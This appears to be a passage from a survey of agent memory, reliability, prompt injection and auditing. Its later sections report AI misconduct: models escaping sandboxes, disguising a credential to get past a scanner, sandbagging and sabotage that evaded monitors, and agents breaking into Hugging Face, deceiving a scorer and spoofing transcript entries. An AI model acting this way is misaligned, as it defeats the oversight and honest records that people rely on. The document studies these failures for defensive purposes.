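The experiment is small, with four files and two models from the same developer. In further runs with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reasoning helped at every size, but it helped the largest model least, by 11.5 points. Models in commercial coding agents are probably far larger, and may need to write less down to act safely on a plain fact. The prompt always held the full history, so the results are weak evidence about agents whose old observations have been masked or summarised, for which notes could matter much more. An agent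 that reasons also does more computation than one that does not, and the test with dots controls for the length of the text but not for every other difference.

### Progression of States

An accurate list of facts did little for these small models, partly because it did not tell them what to do next. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, describe a record that includes the unfinished parts of the task alongside the facts. Their system, called Progression of States, writes its record as

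Bₜ = (Wₜ, G, Δᴱₜ, Δᴬₜ)

Here Wₜ lists the objects relevant to the task, the present condition of each in ordinary language, and the relations between them. Each condition and relation has a confidence score and a note of its source. G is the goal. Δᴱₜ lists what the agent still has to find out, and Δᴬₜ lists what it still has to bring about. If the task is to put a clean mug in the microwave, "which cabinet holds a mug?" belongs in Δᴱₜ and "the mug is not yet clean" in Δᴬₜ.

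The agent picks one unfinished item and stays with it until it is resolved. It chooses each action from the record instead of from the transcript. After the action, the record changes in stages:

1. The model drafts a new record from the old one, the action and the observation.
2. A separate model call, the Belief Sentinel, looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that the evidence does not support.
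3. The model compares these objections with the evidence and corrects its draft.
4. The harness stores the corrected version, and the agent acts on it.

The Sentinel also reviews the whole record periodically, every 8 steps on most tests. Luo and colleagues start from the definition of a belief state, but their record is not a probability distribution, because the confidence scores are independent and need not add up to 1. The model also updates the record using its own judgement instead of the update formula.

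A consistent record can still describe an agent that is getting nowhere. To detect this, the system looks at the last eight updates and calculates a health score,

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of items unfinished at the start of that window that stayed unfinished throughout it. S is the share of updates that made no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the record returns to an earlier condition. The system calculates P separately for things to learn and things to do, and uses whichever gives the lower score. It treats the agent as stuck when H falls to 0.25 or below. If every item is still open and six of the eight updates made no progress, H = 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25, so the system treats the agent as stuck. If the agent has closed one of four items and the updates are the same, H = 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44, which is above the threshold.

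Jonsson and Backstrom's agent, which switches q off and on forever and never makes p true, would score zero because its goal stays unmet (P = 1) and its record returns to the same condition every second step (R = 1). Progression of States would class this as a cycle and prompt the model to break the repeated step. Its two other classes cover a record that has stopped changing and one that changes without bringing the chosen item any closer. The harness also prompts the model to look for progress in the form of new evidence when the agent lacks a fact, and a change in the environment when it lacks a result.

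In one test, an agent had to find out why a company's inventory service was slow. It kept searching logs without establishing whether the service was waiting for a database or was busy with its own processing. At step 22, the system classed the record as static and prompted the agent for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more actions that achieved little, the agent looked at processor activity, which had risen during the incident, and submitted the right diagnosis at step 27. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the processor data alone did not determine the answer.

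### Results, ablations and cost

Luo and colleagues used four tests. ALFWorld is the household game from the ReAct experiments. LOCA-Bench has 525 office and data tasks, whose environment descriptions run from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. RCA-100 has 103 software failures, and the agent must name the kind of fault and its location. ClinDiag has 604 medical cases, in which the agent asks questions about a patient and then gives a diagnosis. Each cell shows the percentages of tasks solved with the whole transcript, with the best of four other ways of managing the history, and with Progression of States, in that order.

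| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 / 72.4 / 88.8 | 81.3 / 91.8 / 94.0 | 93.3 / 95.5 / 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 / 52.6 / 56.4 | 69.7 / 70.9 / 74.3 | 62.9 / 65.9 / 70.9 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 / 28.2 / 38.8 | 36.9 / 41.7 / 51.5 | 32.0 / 40.8 / 49.5 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 / 41.9 / 45.0 | 49.2 / 51.8 / 54.8 | 46.9 / 46.2 / 52.2 |

Progression of States came first in all twelve comparisons, though some margins are slim. On ALFWorld with GLM-5.3, it solved 130 of 134 games, against 125 with the plain transcript and 128 with the best rival. On RCA-100, it beat the best rival by nine to eleven points across three models. That benchmark has only 103 cases, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and the consistent gain across models is more convincing than the separate results. The advantage grew with the length of the task material, and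 on the longest LOCA-Bench tasks the system beat the best rival by 10.7 to 16 points.

The checks account for much of the gain. Removing the consistency check lowered the ALFWorld score with Qwen3.7-Plus from 88.8% to 73.9%. On LOCA-Bench, the unchecked record scored 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7% with the three models, against 43.6%, 69.7% and 62.9% for the plain transcript. On those tasks, keeping a record was no better overall than keeping the history unless the record was checked against the evidence. On RCA-100, however, the unchecked record still beat the plain transcript by 6.8 to 15.5 points. Removing the check lowered scores by less than a point on ClinDiag, where detecting stuck agents mattered more, at 2.7 to 4 points.

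Some failures had nothing to do with the record. The system succeeded only 36% to 41% of the time on LOCA-Bench tasks that required the agent to change the environment, such as updating a shop's stock. Luo and colleagues attribute this to unreliable use of tools. In the medical cases, the agent often had the right information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, Progression of States used about 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times as many as the plain transcript, which used about 356,000.

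| Part of the system | Tokens per case |
|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 281,000 |
| Updating the record | 697,000 |
| Checking the record and the agent's progress | 822,000 |

The short record reduced the tokens used to choose actions by about 21%, but maintaining it used several times as many tokens as it saved. The comparison limits every method to the same number of actions, but not the same number of tokens. A plain agent with five times its usual token budget could try each diagnosis several times and compare the answers, but Luo and colleagues did not test this. Their token counts also leave out the effect of caching, which would favour the plain transcript.

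### Labels for uncertainty and links to evidence

*Agent-BRACE* trains small models to write the record, so keeping it takes little compute. After each observation, one model rewrites a list of short claims about the environment and gives each claim one of seven labels, ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". Another model picks the next action from the goal, the claims and the latest observation. The researchers trained the two models together by reinforcement learning on one kind of text adventure game. The amount of text stays nearly constant however long the game lasts.

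With a 3-billion-parameter model, the system won an average of 72.8% of games across the training game and two others, compared with 59.5% for the best rival. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it won 79.3%, compared with 74.0%. In a cooking game that neither version had trained on, the larger version won 69.0% of games, while a rival trained to act without a record won 75.5%. On ALFWorld, the larger version scored 30.7%, about three points more than the same rival, but both scored far below the larger models in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

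The labels helped the agents. When the researchers reduced the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown", the average fell by 14 points for the larger model and 4.5 for the smaller. The evidence that the labels are accurate is weaker. The researchers turned each label into a probability and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between that probability and the truth, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A claim marked "probable", which counts as 0.75, adds 0.0625 if it is true and 0.5625 if it is false. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. *Agent-BRACE* describes the later labels as better than chance, but always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than 0.28. The conversion may partly explain this, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of about zero, when an agent that does not know should be near 0.5.

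A short record may also leave out a detail that becomes important later, a problem that *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses. In its example, a traveller books hotel A for $200 and asks the agent to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. After several other arrangements, the price of B falls to $160. Switching looks sensible unless the agent still has a record of the $80 fee for cancelling A, which brings the total to $240.

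FlowState stores each preference, tool result, judgement and finished product as a separate entry outside the context window, with links between them. A judgement such as "book hotel A" links to the cancellation terms, which link to the original text of the hotel's policy. The model receives an index of earlier entries with short summaries, opens an entry when it needs one, and can follow the links from there. It can add to the record, open old entries and act in the same reply, without a separate call for each.

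With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState used 43.2% fewer tokens than the full transcript on MemoryArena, a set of tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones, and 40.6% fewer on τ³-Bench, which simulates customer service. On τ³-Bench, it raised the share of cases handled correctly from 58% to 78% for airlines and from 73.7% to 81.6% for retail. The rate of complete success on MemoryArena rose less, from 0% to 5.3% in web shopping, from 0.37% to 0.74% in travel planning, from 30% to 37.5% in mathematics and from 55% to 60% in physics.

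Changing either half of the design made the results worse. When fixed rules generated the entries at the end of each subtask, instead of the model writing them as it worked, complete successes in shopping and travel fell to zero. When the model saw every old entry in full, token use in shopping rose from 45 million to 115 million and complete successes fell.

FlowState can retrieve the policy that the agent read on the day of the booking, but it cannot detect whether the hotel has changed it since. Li and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could "carry outdated or incorrect assumptions into later decisions". They also cite STALE, a 2026 test in which agents failed to recognise that an old memory was out of date even when newer information was available. Qwen3-8B made a similar mistake when it moved the newly locked file.

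### When a prediction can stand in for a look

The update formula makes a prediction before it uses an observation, and developers can train a model to do the same. Such a model, often called a world model, learns from records of actions and their results to produce the text that the environment would probably return. Pengi had no world model, but an agent with one could predict an action's result before taking it.

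Earlier reinforcement-learning systems learned predictors like this for games. *Agent-BRACE* notes that they assumed a fixed set of numerical state variables, which an open-ended text environment does not provide. A text predictor also works from only the small part of the state that fits in its context, so it cannot predict the contents of a file it has never read.

An agent can predict a result instead of observing it when its existing knowledge determines that result. Etzioni's softbot used its local closed-world knowledge to predict what a new listing of a folder would show, and it was wrong only when someone else had changed the folder.

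In the lock experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi tested how well language models make such predictions by asking them whether a given file was currently locked, in effect asking what a check would report. They scored the answers with a measure that is 1 when the model rates every locked file as more likely to be locked than every unlocked one, and 0.5 when the model is guessing.

| What had happened since the history last gave the file's lock | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning |
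|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toggle | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| An odd number of toggles | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-8B was almost perfect when nothing had changed. After a change, its immediate answers were less accurate than guessing, because it tended to repeat the old value. Reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy for Qwen3-8B but none for Qwen3.5-9B. These models' predictions were therefore least reliable after a change, when a check was most useful.

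An agent must also avoid treating a prediction as evidence. In the earlier example, before consulting the monitor, the agent put the chance that beta.log was locked at 24.4%. Suppose it had instead predicted the monitor's most likely reading, "unlocked", and used that in the formula as if it were real. The probability of a lock would have fallen to 0.1 × 0.244 ÷ (0.1 × 0.244 + 0.9 × 0.756), or about 3.5%. The agent would have gone from 76% to 97% sure that the file was unlocked without any new evidence.

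A reliable look is then worth taking when p × L > c, where c is the time or money the look takes, L is the time or money lost to a wrong prediction, and p is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Rereading a file takes about a second, so if a bad edit takes ten minutes to repair, rereading is worthwhile whenever the chance that the file has changed is above 1 in 600. If the look is a test suite that runs for twenty minutes and a mistake takes an hour to fix, the chance of a wrong prediction has to be above 1 in 3. Prediction is more useful for slow or expensive checks than for the files and listings that coding agents reread all day.

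Prediction is also useful when an agent cannot observe an outcome before acting. An agent about to send a password to a colleague can check which conversation is open, but it can observe the effect of sending the message only by sending it. A prediction that Mike would receive Mark's password would be useful even if such predictions were sometimes wrong.

### Records and the situated view

Progression of States departs furthest from Brooks's advice, because its agent acts on a description of its surroundings instead of on the surroundings. Its results are good evidence that a maintained record can help on long tasks whose facts are scattered over many observations. The robots of the 1980s never faced such tasks. Brooks limited his firm conclusion to very simple levels of intelligence, so these results do not contradict it.

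The ablations also support part of his case. On LOCA-Bench, a record that was not checked against the evidence did no better overall than a transcript, although it still helped on the diagnostic tests. The check relies partly on the latest observation. All three systems still choose one action at a time and revise their records after seeing what happened, rather than carrying out a planned sequence of steps blind.

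Designers of these agents have reached a compromise similar to the one robot builders had reached by the 1990s, when Toto kept a map of landmarks and Phoenix combined reflexes with a planner. The main advance is that a language model can write and revise the record in ordinary words, so nobody has to define beforehand everything it might contain. The record can still become outdated, as it could in Phoenix, whose planner might keep relying on a position the bulldozer had already left. In the lock task, the background job reports every toggle, and in ALFWorld nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Neither task tests how well a record works when a colleague changes something without telling anyone, which is the situation that re-observation handles best.

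## Predicting and auditing a looping agent, 2024 to 2026

A looping agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the one before, so nobody can read through its run in advance. Trials can show how often the agent succeeds and how much its runs vary, and people can check beforehand which actions its harness blocks. After a run, the harness may have recorded every step, but the record does not always show why the agent took each one.

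### How much repeated runs differ

Users cannot predict from an average success rate whether an agent will complete a particular task tomorrow. In 2024 Shunyu Yao, who had led the work on ReAct, and three colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks, so a task with success probability p contributes pᵏ to the average. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

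Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a related measure, outcome consistency. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time, so two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
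|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 100% on six tasks, 0% on four | 60% on every task |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1 | 0.04 |

A user can learn which six tasks to give agent A. No amount of experience tells the user when agent B will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and work with files, the agents used a ReAct-style loop. The other benchmark was a set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks, chosen because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. The researchers also combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Over the two years, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly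 at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. In the login repair, for example, one run might test, read, read, edit and test, while another might test, read, edit, read and test. Both runs contain the same actions, but two of the five positions differ, so the researchers' measure of order would give 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. They point out that such variation makes it harder to audit an agent for compliance, because an auditor who has checked one run cannot assume that the next will follow the same path.

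The models were set to always take the most probable token where they allowed it, which should have removed deliberate randomness. The remaining randomness comes from sources such as arithmetic rounding, which varies with how busy the provider's servers are. A loop can magnify these tiny differences. If one run opens a different file at step 3, it receives different text, and every later decision starts from a different transcript. Suppose that two runs that have matched so far have a 95% chance of choosing the same action at each step. The chance that they still match after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

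Runs that take different paths can still reach the same result. When Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as without the faults. Paraphrasing the request hurt many models more. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. The study used one harness for each test and no plan-first agents, so it cannot separate variation caused by the loop from variation caused by the model.

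Vague requests can also make an agent's results vary between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why an agent that operates a desktop computer may complete a task once and fail when it tries again. They found that reliability depended on how the request specified the task as well as on how the agent's behaviour varied. A request to "tidy up the login code" leaves open what counts as tidy, and each run may interpret it differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend letting agents ask about such ambiguities so that the person who made the request can resolve them.

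Trials therefore let a developer estimate how often an agent will fail. Thirty successes in thirty runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, because an agent that failed 10% of the time would succeed in all thirty only about 4% of the time. This estimate applies only to runs like the trials, with the same kind of request and no one trying to mislead the agent.

### Text that redirects the agent

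Everything the agent reads goes into the same transcript as the user's request, so a sentence in a file can influence the model as an instruction would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that involved no attacker. An internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A sandbox was meant to keep it off the internet, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work.

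An attacker can exploit the same weakness by placing instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a code comment that an agent is likely to read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack is well suited to looping agents because they read new text and use it to decide what to do next.

Training has made models much harder to redirect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injection attempts that models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. An automated attacker produced these attempts, so the figures do not describe ordinary web pages. But the remaining failures matter for an agent that meets many attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be about 19%, compared with 98% at the earlier rate.

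### Fixing the steps before reading

A plan-first agent avoids part of this risk by design. ReWOO plans all its steps before seeing any results. This was meant to save text, but it also means that hostile text arrives too late to change the steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the newest bug report and e-mail a summary to a colleague, Priya, and someone has hidden a request in the report to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The agent has already planned to read the report, summarise it and send the summary to Priya, so the hidden request cannot add a step that sends the list.

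| What the text in the report asks for | Looping agent | Plan-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| An extra step, such as opening the customer list | May do it | Cannot, because the plan has no such step |
| A different recipient | May do it | Cannot, if the address came from the user's request |
| A false statement in the summary | May include it | May include it |
| A sensible extra step, such as reading an attached log | Can do it | Cannot |

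The third row shows a gap in the protection, because the model that writes the summary still reads the hostile text. The last row shows the drawback that the plan excludes useful instructions along with harmful ones, because nothing in the report can add a step.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that guards the data as well as the steps. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate model, which has no tools, extracts details such as a date or an address from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, and before every tool call it checks whether a value from that source may go to that destination. It could therefore stop the agent from sending a summary to an address it found in the report, even if the plan had not specified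 the address.

In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, CaMeL completed several percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and used more text. The loss is modest given that CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on the model resisting the attack, but it is an average over tasks that a planner could mostly lay out beforehand. CaMeL would do worse on a request to "do what Priya's e-mail asks", because the steps are in the e-mail.

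Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position by argument in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They describe several restricted designs, including one that fixes the plan first, and assess how useful an agent remains under each. All the designs follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, and recommend building agents for specific tasks instead.

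### Approving a plan and approving each step

A person can use a plan as a checkpoint, but approving it is more useful when the plan is specific. For the login repair, an agent that had read nothing could only propose to run the tests, find the cause, fix it and run the tests again. Nobody would object to that plan, but it does not mention line 42. Reading the files first would let the agent write a more informative plan, but it would also let any hostile text in them shape the plan, so informed approval conflicts with protection against injection.

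Approving each step gives the reviewer something definite to check. At turn 3, the person would see the old line, the new line and the file that contains them. But at 15 seconds a decision, 200 steps take 50 minutes, and a person who has approved 150 harmless file reads may not study the next request closely. Harnesses therefore usually require approval only for sensitive actions, such as deleting data or spending money.

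Either kind of approval works only if the harness enforces it. Rabanser and colleagues cite two failures from 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. A model may or may not follow an instruction in the transcript, but a harness that holds back the delete command until a person agrees does not rely on the model in the same way.

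Step approval can also fail because each command may pass on its own when the purpose is visible only in the sequence. OpenAI found this weakness in the long-running model that published its contest results. In a different task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a credential and stopped the first attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner.

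### Monitoring the whole sequence

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after such incidents and in July 2026 described a new safeguard. A monitor now checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a security boundary. If it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the agent's actions and decides whether to let it continue. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models did this less well in long runs.

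OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent could not find a computer it had been using, so it logged in to its owner's other machines and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI gives no detection rate. It also notes that the model may act differently in a replay, so some of the original misconduct may never have reached the monitor.

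Nobody can approve an agent's path beforehand, so a monitor of this kind is meant to detect a bad one before it ends. Monitoring helps less when a single step does the damage, such as sending an e-mail that the agent cannot recall. It also interrupts legitimate work, and OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version conservative. The company has since extended monitoring to every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, by outside customers and staff, at what it calls "significant compute cost". For OpenAI's internal work, the system pages people who can stop a run.

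### What a session log records

After a run, the main evidence of what the agent did is the session log, the durable record of every message, tool call and result. Anthropic learned that it matters where this log is kept when it built its hosted agent service. In the first version, the log, the harness and the sandbox where the agent ran its code shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. A fault in the harness, a lost network message and a failed container looked the same from outside, so engineers had to open the container to find out which had happened, and it often held the user's data.

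The later version separates the three parts:

- The session log sits outside both the harness and the sandbox. The harness only adds events to it.
- The harness keeps nothing that it cannot afford to lose. If it crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.
- The sandbox is one more tool that the harness calls. If it dies, the model receives an error message and can ask for a new one.

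Anthropic made these changes for reliability and security. The sandbox can no longer reach passwords and access tokens, so a hostile instruction cannot make the agent's code read them, whatever path the run takes. The design also helps auditors, because the agent's code cannot reach the log and a crash does not erase earlier entries. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

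To know what text the model acted on at each step, an auditor needs the event log and either the exact input to each model call or the version of the harness and a way to rerun its rules. The harness may rearrange or trim events before the model receives them, so the log can contain a user's warning from turn 12 that was missing from the model's input at turn 80.

Even with the exact input, an auditor cannot tell what the agent took to be true. In the lock experiment, a small model without reasoning usually broke the rule when its history contained the correct, current setting. An auditor who found "locked" in the log could reasonably conclude that the agent knew the file was locked and moved it anyway. But the agent might equally have failed to use the entry, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

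An explicit state record narrows the gap because the harness can save every version of it. An auditor can then see what the agent had recorded, but not whether the agent acted on the record. In the same experiment, small models moved files that an accurate table listed as locked.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a statement of what the agent took to be true. In the lock experiment, the command followed the conclusion of the reasoning, but changing a single fact in the reasoning almost never changed the command. A sentence such as "the file is unlocked, so I will move it" is therefore good evidence of what the agent is about to do, but weaker evidence of why.

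The reasoning may also be missing. Some prompt formats delete it after each turn, and Codex encrypts part of it, so a user auditing the log cannot read that part.

Models may also become better at keeping things out of their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that monitorability has fallen relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses the term for how much an observer can detect about a model's conduct from its reasoning. Astra can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it managed to underperform on purpose in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the drop "a substantial decrease".

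OpenAI's main qualification is that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

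### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

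METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt so far to reconstruct what looping agents did and why. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and to a copy of the shared storage that the agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR states that the text discloses any removal important to its conclusions.

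The investigators could tell fairly well from the records who took part. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators looked for the action that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

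The agents' reasoning also suggested that most of them mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. This corrected a July report in The Decoder that they had broken in to steal solutions to their test. METR used an AI model to label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 of them wanted information about the scorer. This was the main reason for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully.

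One finding depended almost entirely on the agents' written reasoning. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass, yet they kept working for days on ways to deceive the scorer. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, a check OpenAI had not built. This false belief explained much of what they did, but it did not appear in the log of their actions.

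In their reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the break-in was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to do so.

Several things remained uncertain:

| Gap in the evidence | What METR could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
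| False entries | At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls whose recorded command or result was not the real one | Whether subtler falsifications escaped the search |
| Missing entries | The transcripts hold a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | What the missing parts contained |
| Times | The approximate time of each action, checked against 20 exact times from OpenAI | The exact order of events that happened close together |
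| Sudden endings | Many agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July | Why they stopped |

The false entries limit what a log can prove, because the agents had found a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. In a typical test, the transcript showed a command that prints REAL, but the recorded result was SPOOFTEST. METR found only small, obvious trials of this sort, and the agents seem to have wanted to fool the scorer, not human readers. METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries.

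Keeping a log outside the agent's reach, as Anthropic does, would protect the entries once written. It would not by itself expose a false result, because the log can only store what the sandbox returns. To detect one, an auditor would need independent evidence, such as the network's record of which machines the sandbox contacted.

The other main difficulty was the volume of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, the set held 2.6 billion, which would take a person about 72 years to read at 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year. METR therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

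Those assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were analyzing. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had slanted its account of the other agents. The investigators spot-checked what they could and say that a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

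They also could not test an explanation by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A new run might have behaved differently anyway. When an agent's behavior varies between runs, repeating a run can show its tendencies, but establishing what it did in the original run requires the record of that run.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outside access depended on OpenAI's consent. The investigators returned twice at OpenAI's invitation and received the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit.

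### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor a system after its release and supervise its operation. Providers, and the organisations that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must include the start and end of each use, the database consulted, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

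These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit decisions and policing, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety law covers. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

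Under the EU AI Act, an agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but a coding agent that repairs a login page normally would not. For the hiring agent, Article 12 requires a log of events but does not mention the model's reasoning. An employer could keep a record of every tool call for six months and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant what the agent had taken to be true about her.
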